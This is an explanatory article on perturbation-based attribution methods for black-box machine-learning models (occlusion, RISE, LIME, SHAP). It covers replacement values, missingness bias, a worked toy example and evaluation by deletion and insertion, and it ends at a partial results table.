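# Explaining black-box models by perturbing their inputs: RISE, LIME and SHAP

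## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

Perturbation-based explanation methods estimate which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The user removes or alters parts of the input, runs the model again on each altered copy, and turns the changes in the output into one score per part. The input may be a photograph, a sentence or one patient's row in a hospital table. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the approach as "an input-output experiment". All the evidence comes from the model's inputs and outputs.

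Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, goes back to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus slid a patch across an image and recorded how a classifier's score changed at each position. Later methods remove many parts at once. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) fits a simple model to the results near one input. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the output among the parts by a rule from game theory. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, 2018) averages the model's scores over thousands of randomly masked copies of an image.

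### The task and its vocabulary

For a trained model f and an input x, let f(x) be one number in the output, such as an image classifier's probability for "dog". An *attribution* gives each part of x a number meant to express how much that part mattered to f(x). *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one real number per input variable, with higher numbers for more important variables. This definition leaves open what importance means, which Fel calls the crux of the matter. Much of the difference between the methods is in how they define importance.

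*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from other kinds of explanation, which use examples, rules or counterfactuals (changed inputs that would have led to a different output). Most attributions are *local*, meaning that they concern a single prediction. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) gives the example of a forecast for a particular patient. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ, since a table column that matters little on average may still decide the prediction for one patient.

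A *black box* is a model that one can query with inputs without using its weights, gradients or internal states. The owner may keep these secret, as with the commercial pathology models that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) mentions, or the user may be able to inspect them but choose not to. A *white-box method* uses this internal information. Fel's examples include saliency maps, which need the gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes), and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a network's last convolutional layer and so works only on differentiable convolutional networks. A method that needs only inputs and outputs is *model-agnostic*, so the same code can run on a neural network, a random forest, which has no gradient, or a model available through a company's interface.

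This generality requires extra computing time, measured here in *forward passes*. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a quick step backwards through the last layer, whereas RISE needs about 8,000 forward passes for one explanation, by Fel's count. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* lists the thousands of passes per scanned slide among the main practical constraints in that field.

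The remaining terms describe the experiment itself. A *part* is the unit that the user keeps or removes: an image region, a word, a sentence or a table column. Single pixels make poor parts. As Pihlgren and Främling (2024) note in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, the information in an image generally lies in relationships between many pixels, so altering one of them is unlikely to have much effect. A *mask* is a list with a 1 for each part to keep and a 0 for each part to remove (RISE also uses values in between). Most models cannot run on an input with holes in it, so something has to go where a part used to be: a *replacement value*, such as grey, blur or a typical number. With mask m and replacement r, the model receives

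m · x + (1 − m) · r

computed part by part. A mask of ones and zeros picks out a set S of kept parts, and *v(S)* stands for the model's score on that input. With every part in place, v(S) is just f(x). Every perturbation-based attribution is a calculation on values of v.

### The case for leaving the model closed

Explaining a model only from its inputs and outputs lets an engineer use whichever model performs best. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave this as a reason to treat even a model that can be inspected as a black box, and it has become the standard one. The prevailing advice when they wrote *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* was to use models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees, rule lists and linear models with few terms. They thought this gave up too much. For example, no short list of rules will judge the sentiment of a sentence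 accurately, because the vocabulary is so large and words interact in such complicated ways.

Separating the explanation from the model also allows the same model to be explained in several forms, whereas a readable model fixes the form in advance. One user may want the evidence for a prediction, while another who is debugging wants the evidence against it. Users also differ in how much detail they accept. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

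The third freedom is that the explanation can use a different representation from the model. A text model may run on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but the explanation can still use words, because the user removes words and the model converts the rest to embeddings. A team can therefore replace its model without retraining the people who read the explanations, and can compare two unrelated models in the same terms. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, still calls flexibility the approach's biggest strength.

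The argument is good against restricting oneself to simple models. It is weaker against white-box methods for complex models, which also leave the choice of model fairly free and can reveal things that inputs and outputs do not. Ribeiro and colleagues also listed difficulties with treating a model as a black box. Explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different contexts. Some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations, so a black box may be unacceptable in them. It is also harder to feed a user's corrections back into a model treated as closed.

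Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain how two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a recurrent neural network on sentence embeddings, classified the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations were bar charts of word weights, so a reader could compare two completely different models at a glance. For the neural network, "not" and "bad" each received a positive weight, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that only the two words together produced the positive prediction. This is an *interaction*, a joint effect of several parts that is not the sum of their separate effects. The chart does not reveal the interaction, since a model that counted each word as good on its own could have produced the same bars.

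Explanations from these methods can be *generic*, meaning that one set of scores may fit many different models and reveal little about the one being explained. They can also be *unstable*, meaning that scores may shift with the random seed, the settings, a small change of input or the model's architecture. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists sampling variability among the drawbacks of model-agnostic methods, because they interpret a model from a sample of inputs and outputs, and another sample may give a different explanation. However, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, calls the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives little weight to samples far from the original input. This is a reason to expect some robustness, but the amount depends on the model and the number of samples, and only repeated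 runs can measure it.

### Five steps

Pihlgren and Främling break the procedure for images into segmenting, sampling, perturbing, predicting and attributing. The same sequence serves for text and tables.

1. Divide the input into parts. For an image this may be a regular grid, often 7 by 7, or a set of *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Text splits into words or sentences, and a table arrives already divided into columns.
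2. Choose the masks. Removing one part at a time from a 7-by-7 grid takes 49 masks, plus one run on the intact image. Trying every combination would take 2^49, or about 563 trillion, so methods that combine removals draw a sample. Pihlgren and Främling tested random samples of 50, 400 and either 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the model.
3. Replace the removed parts. For images a solid colour is the most common filling. Papers often write that they set pixels to zero, which sounds like black. In the original RISE software and many similar set-ups, however, the program first rescales the colours so that zero stands for the average colour of the training images.
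4. Run the model on each altered copy and record the score of interest, usually the probability of the class that the model chose for the intact input.
5. Compute one score per part from the pairs of masks and outputs.

*Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly the same sequence for model-agnostic methods in general, including global ones. Its scheme has no dividing step and treats LIME's fitting of a simple model as another way to aggregate predictions. The agreement is useful because the original papers present each method as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which step causes a good or bad result.

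The model is not used until the fourth step. A person or a software package's default settings determine everything before it, and those choices affect the scores. For instance, no tissue sample contains a patch of solid colour, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that such artefacts on a pathology slide distort the attribution.

### Three choices that define a method

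Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, collected 26 methods and found that three choices are enough to specify each one: how it removes parts of the input, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each part's influence. The four methods named above make the following choices.

| Method | How it removes parts | Behaviour explained | How it summarises influence |
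|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | The prediction | Drop in score when one part goes |
| RISE | Sets them to zero | The prediction | Average score over masks that keep the part |
| LIME | Images: a default value such as grey. Tables: random values that differ from the original | The prediction | The part's coefficient in a simple additive model |
| SHAP | Draws values from data | The prediction | Shapley value: the part's average contribution over all orders of adding parts |

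The third column is the same in every row, but other methods in the collection differ there. Some explain the model's error on an input whose true label is known, which shows whether a part of the input made the prediction more correct, not just higher. Others explain the average error over a dataset, which gives a global explanation. Occlusion and RISE differ only in the last column, so they can rank regions differently even when they use the same altered images.

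Covert and colleagues also specify that a part of the input counts as removed only if the result does not depend on its original value. Blurring an image fails this test because a large smooth object, such as a mountain, remains recognizable after blurring. LIME for tables also fails because it draws a replacement that differs from the original value, so the replacement still carries some information about the original.

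The columns are largely interchangeable. In *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of the work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) built more than 60 new methods by mixing choices from existing ones. They also trace the shared idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds what a factor contributes by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. This is simple with one factor, but with d parts there are 2^d possible sets to compare, and the summaries of RISE, LIME and SHAP in principle use all of them. The thousands of random masks approximate that full calculation.

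Explanations of the same prediction can differ depending on the choices made in producing them, even when the arithmetic is correct. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that these should be printed beside any heatmap or ranking it produces.

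### A dog, in four parts

The differences are easy to calculate in a small made-up example. A classifier receives a photograph of a dog on a lawn, divided into four parts: head, body, tail and grass. Its score for "dog" is 0.9 if the head is visible or if the body and tail are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The grass doesn't affect the score, so the sixteen possible sets of parts reduce to eight.

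| Parts kept (with or without grass) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Head | 0.9 |
| Body | 0 |
| Tail | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.9 |
| Head and tail | 0.9 |
| Body and tail | 0.9 |
| Head, body and tail | 0.9 |

The table follows the rule "head, or else body and tail". The rule contains an alternative (either route is enough) and an interaction (body and tail count only together). The table leaves out any effect that the removal itself might have on the score, such as the effect of a grey patch where the head was.

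Real classifiers sometimes behave this way. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch is enough for a confident classification, but removing that patch does not lower the confidence, just as the dog scores 0.9 with only a head and 0.9 with everything else. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 patches and systematically searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a convolutional network's original confidence. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough.

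Images with two non-overlapping sets, like the dog, were less common. Even the widest search found only one non-overlapping set for 79% of the images, and two for 15%. If the sets could share one patch, the proportion with only one fell to 59%. The search follows only the most promising combinations, so it may have missed some sets.

This either-or behaviour also depends on the type of network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found that older convolutional networks tend towards it, while transformers tend to combine many patches to reach a decision. They took small sufficient sets of patches, deleted patches one by one, and counted the reduced sets that still gave at least half the network's confidence on the full image. The convolutional network VGG19 averaged about 330 such sets, and the transformer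 Swin-T about 7,270. For a model like Swin-T, a table of v(S) would contain many values between 0 and 0.9, because losing one part often lowers the score only a little.

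## Removing parts of an input and filling the gap

The simplest way to score a part is to remove it alone and subtract the new output from the old one:

score of part i = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

A part's score is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Scoring an input with d parts takes d + 1 forward passes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) called such methods "perturbation-based forward propagation approaches" in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced DeepLIFT, a white-box competitor. They complained that the older methods were slow and can underrate evidence that the input contains more than once, and both complaints still apply.

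### One part at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus occluded parts of photographs with a grey square to find out whether an image classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the network's strongest internal feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what the output depends on. Zeiler and Fergus showed only three such photographs, which demonstrate the technique but are too few to establish how often classifiers locate the object.

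A detailed map requires many runs of the model, one for each position of the square. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square 29 pixels wide has 196 possible positions in each direction, or 38,416 in all. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), Agarwal and Nguyen moved the square three pixels at a time, which leaves 4,356 positions. They warn that researchers often choose the square's size, step and colour by rule of thumb, and that a different choice can change the map radically.

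In-silico mutagenesis applies the same idea to DNA. Zhou and Troyanskaya (2015) changed single letters in a computer copy of a genetic sequence and measured the effect on a network's output. Each letter has three alternatives, so a sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 forward passes, plus one for the original. Replacing a letter leaves no gap to fill. However, each score measures the effect of one substitution, so changing an A to a G may give a different score from changing the same A to a T.

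Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, estimates what a classifier would predict if one feature were unknown. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to do this. The user can label the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow, or retrain the classifier without the feature, which is impractical for a large network. The third option, which works on almost any trained model, is to try many values for the feature and average the predictions, giving common values more weight.

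The method then compares odds instead of probabilities. If p is the probability of the class, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the score, called the *weight of evidence*, is

log₂ odds(feature known) − log₂ odds(feature unknown)

A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a score of about 3.5, and a fall from 0.54 to 0.45 gives about 0.5, although the probability drops by 0.09 both times. The choice of scale can therefore change which part ranks first.

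Zintgraf and colleagues extended the method to images. They removed patches of 10 by 10 pixels, filled each gap with ten samples drawn to suit the surrounding pixels, and averaged the scores of overlapping patches. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face counted as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of the body counted as evidence against it, probably because those parts supported the network's second choice, "white wolf". A 224-by-224 image requires about 460,000 forward passes, and one explanation took 20 to 70 minutes on average, depending on the network.

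The white wolf example shows a complication in any method that uses class probabilities. These probabilities add up to one, so the probability of "cockatoo" can fall either because the evidence for it has been removed or because the evidence for another class has increased. Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps made before and after the network converts its raw class scores into probabilities. In one elephant picture, the raw-score maps looked much alike for the three most likely kinds of elephant. In the probability maps, the ears stood out because they distinguished one kind from the others.

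### When another part can take over

Removing one part at a time fails when the rest of the input still contains enough evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that adds two inputs and caps the result at 1:

y = min(i₁ + i₂, 1)

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input alone drops to 0. Each input therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. This is called *saturation*, because the output is already at its maximum and either input is enough to keep it there.

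Gradient methods also fail here, because a tiny change in either input does not change the output. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference in which both values are 0 and divides the difference in output between the two inputs, giving each 0.5. It does this by passing contributions backwards through the network's layers, so someone who can only query the model cannot use it.

The dog on the lawn has the same problem. Removing any one of the four parts never takes the classifier's score below 0.9, so each part gets an importance score of 0. The parts would also get 0 if the classifier answered "dog" with a score of 0.9 for every picture. The same can happen with real photographs that contain two separate sets of patches, each sufficient for the classification, like some of those that Shitole and colleagues examined.

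Removing parts in pairs would show how the dog's parts combine to affect the score. The score falls to 0 if the head is removed with either the body or the tail, but stays at 0.9 if the body and tail are removed together. Four parts have only six pairs, but a 7-by-7 grid has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples. In *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) call this combinatorial explosion the main challenge for attribution methods.

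### Choosing the parts

Using larger parts is a remedy that takes less computation, since removing one part can then remove all the copies of the evidence. However, the result depends on where the user draws the boundaries. The table below shows the results of applying the same formula to the same dog classifier with four different divisions of the photograph.

| Division of the photograph | Scores |
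|---|---|
| Head / body / tail / grass | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Head / body and tail / grass | 0, 0, 0 |
| Whole dog / grass | 0.9, 0 |
| Head and body / tail and grass | 0.9, 0 |

In the third row, the classifier appears to depend on the dog as a whole. In the fourth row, which looks similar, the tail appears not to matter, although the body and tail together are enough for a score of 0.9. Neither row shows that the head alone is enough.

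The smallest part of an image is a pixel. Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing a single pixel to have no effect, but they measured one. However, they found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against. Larger windows gave smoother maps that were easier to read, but very large ones made the picture blurry. They chose a window size of ten pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, though neither of these visual properties shows that the map matches the model.

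A regular grid cuts across objects, while superpixels follow changes of colour. A superpixel map can therefore trace a dog's outline neatly, but the outline comes from the segmentation program, and the classifier determines only one number per patch. Pihlgren and Främling found that the choice of segmentation also affects how well explanations perform in tests.

In a table, each column is a natural part to remove, but there may be thousands of columns with overlapping meanings. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, worked with models that predict asthma attacks from health records. The records distinguish reflux esophagitis from acute esophagitis, and removing one of these diagnoses may have no detectable effect even if the model relies heavily on diseases of the esophagus in general. Lee and colleagues therefore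 arranged the diagnoses in a tree. They tested a broad group first, and then its members only if erasing the whole group made the model's predictions significantly worse. The asthma task had 8,740 groups and single features to test.

The result is a global explanation at the finest level of detail where the data show an effect. The procedure assumes that a group matters whenever one of its members does, but two features can cancel each other's effects, as Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) point out in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*. If one diagnosis raises the predicted risk and a related one lowers it by the same amount, erasing both may change nothing, and the search would stop before testing either one separately.

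For text, the parts are usually words. This makes the scores easy to read but limits what a user can learn from them. For example, a user who deletes words but never reorders them cannot tell from the scores whether the model depends on word order.

### What goes in the gap

A score compares the original input with a particular substitute. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the substitute by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They were describing DeepLIFT, a white-box method, but the same question applies to black-box methods. For handwritten digits on a black background, they used an all-black image. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or scrambled copies of the sequence.

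If removed parts are filled with black, a part that is already black always gets a score of 0, because filling it leaves the image unchanged. Some brain scans contain such black patches. The method therefore cannot detect when a classifier relies on a region being dark. Filling with grey or the average colour causes the same problem for regions of that colour.

A plain patch also has edges and a shape, which a network may treat as an object. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that uses random pixel values to reduce this risk. Blurring avoids hard edges, but it leaves large shapes recognizable. Drawing values from other inputs, as prediction difference analysis does, produces more natural contents but requires several forward passes for each gap. Sampled values may still clash with the rest of the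 input. A central choice in SHAP is whether these values should depend on the rest of the input.

A generative model can fill the gap with a plausible background. Agarwal and Nguyen used such a model in place of the grey filling in the sliding-square method, partly to make the map less sensitive to the user's settings. In medicine, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes using a generated, disease-free version of the patient's own image as the substitute. The proposal is for white-box methods that follow a path from a reference image to the real one, but it gives a clear baseline for comparison.

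A program can delete a word from a text, but this may change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "not" from "This is not bad" leaves "This is bad", an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in output then measures the effect of reversing the opinion, whereas the user may have wanted the effect of not knowing whether "not" was there. A blank token keeps the gap visible, but a model that wasn't trained with the token may respond to it unpredictably. Ivanovs and colleagues also mention replacing the word with a synonym, which tests the choice of word more than the presence of its meaning.

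### When the altered input is unlike the training data

A photograph with a grey square in it is an *off-distribution* input, meaning that it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Altered table rows can even be impossible, such as a record that lists someone as both male and pregnant. Wang and colleagues note that a model's usual guarantees of accuracy on new data do not extend to off-distribution inputs, and that users may not care how it classifies impossible ones.

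The consequence for the scores is easy to write down. Let u be the output that the model would give if the information in part i disappeared and nothing else changed. Then

v(all) − v(all except i) = [v(all) − u] + [u − v(all except i)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information, and the second is the effect of the filling. The experiment gives only their sum, because nobody can observe u. Suppose that a grey patch over the grass lowers the dog classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.7 because the patch looks like machinery. The grass would then get an importance score of 0.2, although it contains no evidence for a dog.

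In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how large this effect could be. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches step by step. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and deleted them for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A transformer needs no filling because it first turns each patch into a separate token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and can run on only the tokens that remain.

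Blacking out half of each image pushed ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble a picture full of black squares. With only a quarter of the image black, the predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones. The labels changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so lost information is an unlikely cause. They named the effect *missingness bias*. ViT-S's predictions mostly stayed the same or moved to related classes.

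Jain and colleagues then produced LIME explanations with eight different fill colours, using 1,000 altered copies of the image for each. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the patches that LIME ranked highest. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. On ViT-S, they agreed perfectly, but only because deleted patches have no colour, so the agreement does not show whether the explanations were correct.

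The main comparison changed both the network and the method of removal. A further test isolated the effect of the network by painting patches black for ViT-S too. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with deletion, so much of the advantage came from the transformer itself. Filling the gaps with the average colour or random colours gave ResNet-50 about the same bias as black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify the subject of a completely blurred image.

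Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. But the retrained network is a different model, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original. Deleting tokens doesn't change the model's weights, but the user has to change how the model runs, and neither method is possible with only query access.

### Newer fillings and a correction to the output

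Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested eleven replacement values, including fixed colours, noise and shuffled pixels, on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. A good value should remove information while keeping the image close to those the network was trained on. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. No existing value did well on both, and those that removed more information moved the image further from the training images. For most of the values, the models made confident predictions even when the replacement filled the whole image, so an image that looks empty to a person is not necessarily neutral for a network.

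One alternative is to compute a neutral image for each model by adjusting an image until the signal entering the network's last layer is zero. These images gave a better compromise than the existing fill values. They differed greatly between models, which suggests that no single filling can be neutral for all of them. Computing one requires access to the network's internals, so the method loses the main advantage of a black-box explanation.

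Other researchers fill the gap with generated content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends this, arguing that plausible content keeps the altered images in distribution. Picard and colleagues object that plausible content can contain the evidence the user meant to remove. Their example is a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the user removes the snow, the generator paints more snow, and the score barely changes. The generator also paints snow when the user removes the dog, which adds to the evidence for "husky". The objection is strongest for backgrounds, and a user who does not yet know what the model relies on cannot rule the problem out.

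Small remnants of a removed object can cause the same failure. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) combines LIME with an infill program. In one of its examples, a photograph of rose hips, the superpixels missed a thin rim around the fruit, and the program painted the rose hips back in from that rim. Enlarging the removed area by a margin produced a plausible background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped significantly. This margin is another setting the user has to choose.

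An infill program also has its own biases. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to study how people and vision-language models, which take both images and text, describe what is left. A change in the description may partly reflect what the infill program tends to paint, or changes it makes outside the removed area. The researchers therefore regenerated all the images with a second program of a different type, and the gap between people and models remained. Anyone with query access can check an explanation by repeating it with another filling, although agreement does not rule out a fault that both fillings share.

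Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's output rather than change how the gap is filled. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour is still visible. Blacking out patches can evidently cause missingness bias even in transformers.

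They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after removal:

bias = Σ q(c) · log(q(c)/p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after removal. If a model labels half of the intact scans "tumour" but a fifth of the altered ones, the bias is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. A value of 0 means the shares have not changed, though individual predictions may have, since equal numbers of changes in opposite directions cancel out.

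The correction, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores z with Wz + b. Sridhar and colleagues fit W and b so that predictions on altered inputs match those on the intact ones as closely as possible. With two classes, there are only six numbers to fit. On eight medical datasets covering images, text and tables, MCal consistently reduced the bias and often did better than retraining the model or changing its architecture. Changing the replacement value gave inconsistent results. On two of the three tabular datasets, even the model's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

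MCal needs no access to weights, but it needs the model's raw scores for many pairs of intact and altered inputs, and some companies' interfaces to language models do not provide these scores. The attribution also describes the corrected model rather than the one in use. For a brain scan, the attribution scores may be more sensible than the originals even though the hospital's uncorrected classifier still reacts to black patches.

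## RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE removes about half of an image at a time, in thousands of random patterns, and scores each pixel by the model's average output on the copies in which that pixel was visible. Some patterns remove several pieces of evidence together, so RISE can detect evidence that removing one piece at a time would miss. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used it to find out why the network ResNet50 had reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map of pixel scores for "cow" was brightest on a black sheep, while the white sheep supported "sheep". The researchers suggested that the training data may have contained few black sheep. A classifier returns a score for every class on each run, so one set of masked copies is enough for both maps.

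### The algorithm

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the program works as follows.

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability p = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which makes the values change gradually from one cell to the next. Each cell is now about 37 pixels wide, and the mask contains values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut a 224-by-224 window out of the enlarged mask, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
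4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the model and record the score of the class.
5. Repeat this N times. Multiply each mask by its score, add up the results and divide by N · p.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose N by experiment, using 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for the older network VGG16. Sarpong and Commey call the method "embarrassingly parallel" because no run depends on another, so a user with enough processors can do all the runs at once.

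The masks are coarse because switching each pixel on or off independently would cover the image in something like static, and small changes of that kind can change a network's output sharply. There would also be 2^50,176 possible masks instead of 2^49 grids, and a larger space needs a larger sample for a good estimate. The gradual transitions avoid hard edges in the altered image, and the random shift varies where the cell boundaries fall.

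Coarse masks also limit the map's detail. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always visible or hidden together, so they get similar scores whether or not they affect the network's output equally. A smooth patch of colour on the map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the whole patch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* adds that random patterns may not correspond to realistic regions of tissue, and recommends reporting the number, size and spacing of the masks with the map.

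### Deriving the formula

Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the expected score given that the pixel is visible. Let m be a mask of ones and zeros, mᵢ its value at pixel i, and v(m) the model's score on the masked image. The definition is then

RISE score of i = E[v(m) | mᵢ = 1]

Written as a sum over all possible masks, this equals

(1/p) · Σ v(m) · P(m and mᵢ = 1)

because p is the probability that pixel i is visible. The last factor is P(m) for a mask that keeps the pixel and 0 for a mask that removes it, which is the same as mᵢ · P(m). The sum therefore becomes (1/p) · Σ v(m) · mᵢ · P(m). No one can run the model on every mask, so the program averages over N random ones:

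RISE score of i ≈ (1/(N · p)) · Σ v(m) · mᵢ

This is step 5 of the algorithm. The derivation assumes masks of ones and zeros. With the enlarged masks, the same formula gives a weighted average, in which a mask that leaves the pixel half visible counts half as much as one that leaves it fully visible.

We can calculate the average exactly in the small example of the dog on the lawn. Half of the masks that keep the body also keep the head, and these score 0.9. Of the rest, half keep the tail and also score 0.9, while the others score 0. The average score for masks that keep the body is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

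| Part | Mean score when kept (the RISE score) | Mean score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Body | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Tail | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Grass | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

Occlusion gave all four parts a score of 0, while RISE ranks them sensibly. But we can't tell from its scores that the body and tail count only together, and the grass gets more than half the head's score even though the classifier ignores the grass.

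The reason is that a RISE score is an average output and not a difference between outputs. Let K be the mean score when a part is kept and R the mean score when it is removed. The mean over all masks is p · K + (1 − p) · R, and rearranging gives

RISE score = mean score + (1 − p) · (K − R)

For the grass, K and R are equal, so its value is the mean score, 0.5625. For the head, the formula gives 0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.675 = 0.9. The formula adds the same mean score to every part of an image, so the mean doesn't affect the ranking, and a heatmap whose colours run from the lowest value to the highest hides it. The mean does matter when someone reads the values directly or compares two images. If a classifier gave "dog" a score of 0.9 for every picture, all four parts would get 0.9, the same as the head here. A part that lowers the class score gets a value below the mean.

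The formula also shows why the proportion of visible parts matters. If the masks kept 90% of the parts instead of half, K − R for the body would fall from 0.225 to 0.081, because the model could nearly always use the head when the body was hidden. Masks that remove very little therefore have the same weakness as occlusion.

Sampling masks at random adds noise to these exact values. With 100 random masks, the grass would outrank the body in about one attempt in nine, and with 1,000, almost never. A real image has many more cells and needs more masks. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied RISE to weather-forecasting models and compared maps made from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, so even a thousand masks left visible differences. The comparison covered only nine cases.

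Some of the noise comes from the formula, which divides by N · p, the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, rather than the actual number. A pixel that happens to be kept more often than expected therefore scores higher, even if the model gives the same output for every masked image.

### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Researchers had mostly judged heatmaps by whether they highlighted the object a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognize a car partly by the road, in which case a heatmap that correctly highlights the road would score worse. They proposed two tests that use only the model's output.

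*Deletion* removes pixels from the image, from most to least important, and plots the class score against the fraction removed. The result is the area under this curve. A good explanation makes the score drop quickly, so a smaller area is better. *Insertion* starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good explanation then makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

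For the dog, RISE ranks the parts in the order head, body, tail, grass. Deleting the parts in this order gives scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.34. Inserting them into an empty picture gives 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, an area of about 0.79. No other order does better on either test, although deleting the body before the head does equally well.

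The two tests fill the gaps differently. Deletion uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Insertion starts from a blur, because a sharp-edged piece on a plain background can be misclassified, for example as a balloon if the piece is oval. The blurred start raised the scores of all the methods, so the choice of filling affects the tests as well as the explanations.

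The *pointing game*, an older test, counts a hit when a map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over the categories. The test measures agreement with people, which is the same as faithfulness only if the model relies on the object itself.

These were the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet in 2018:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
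|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
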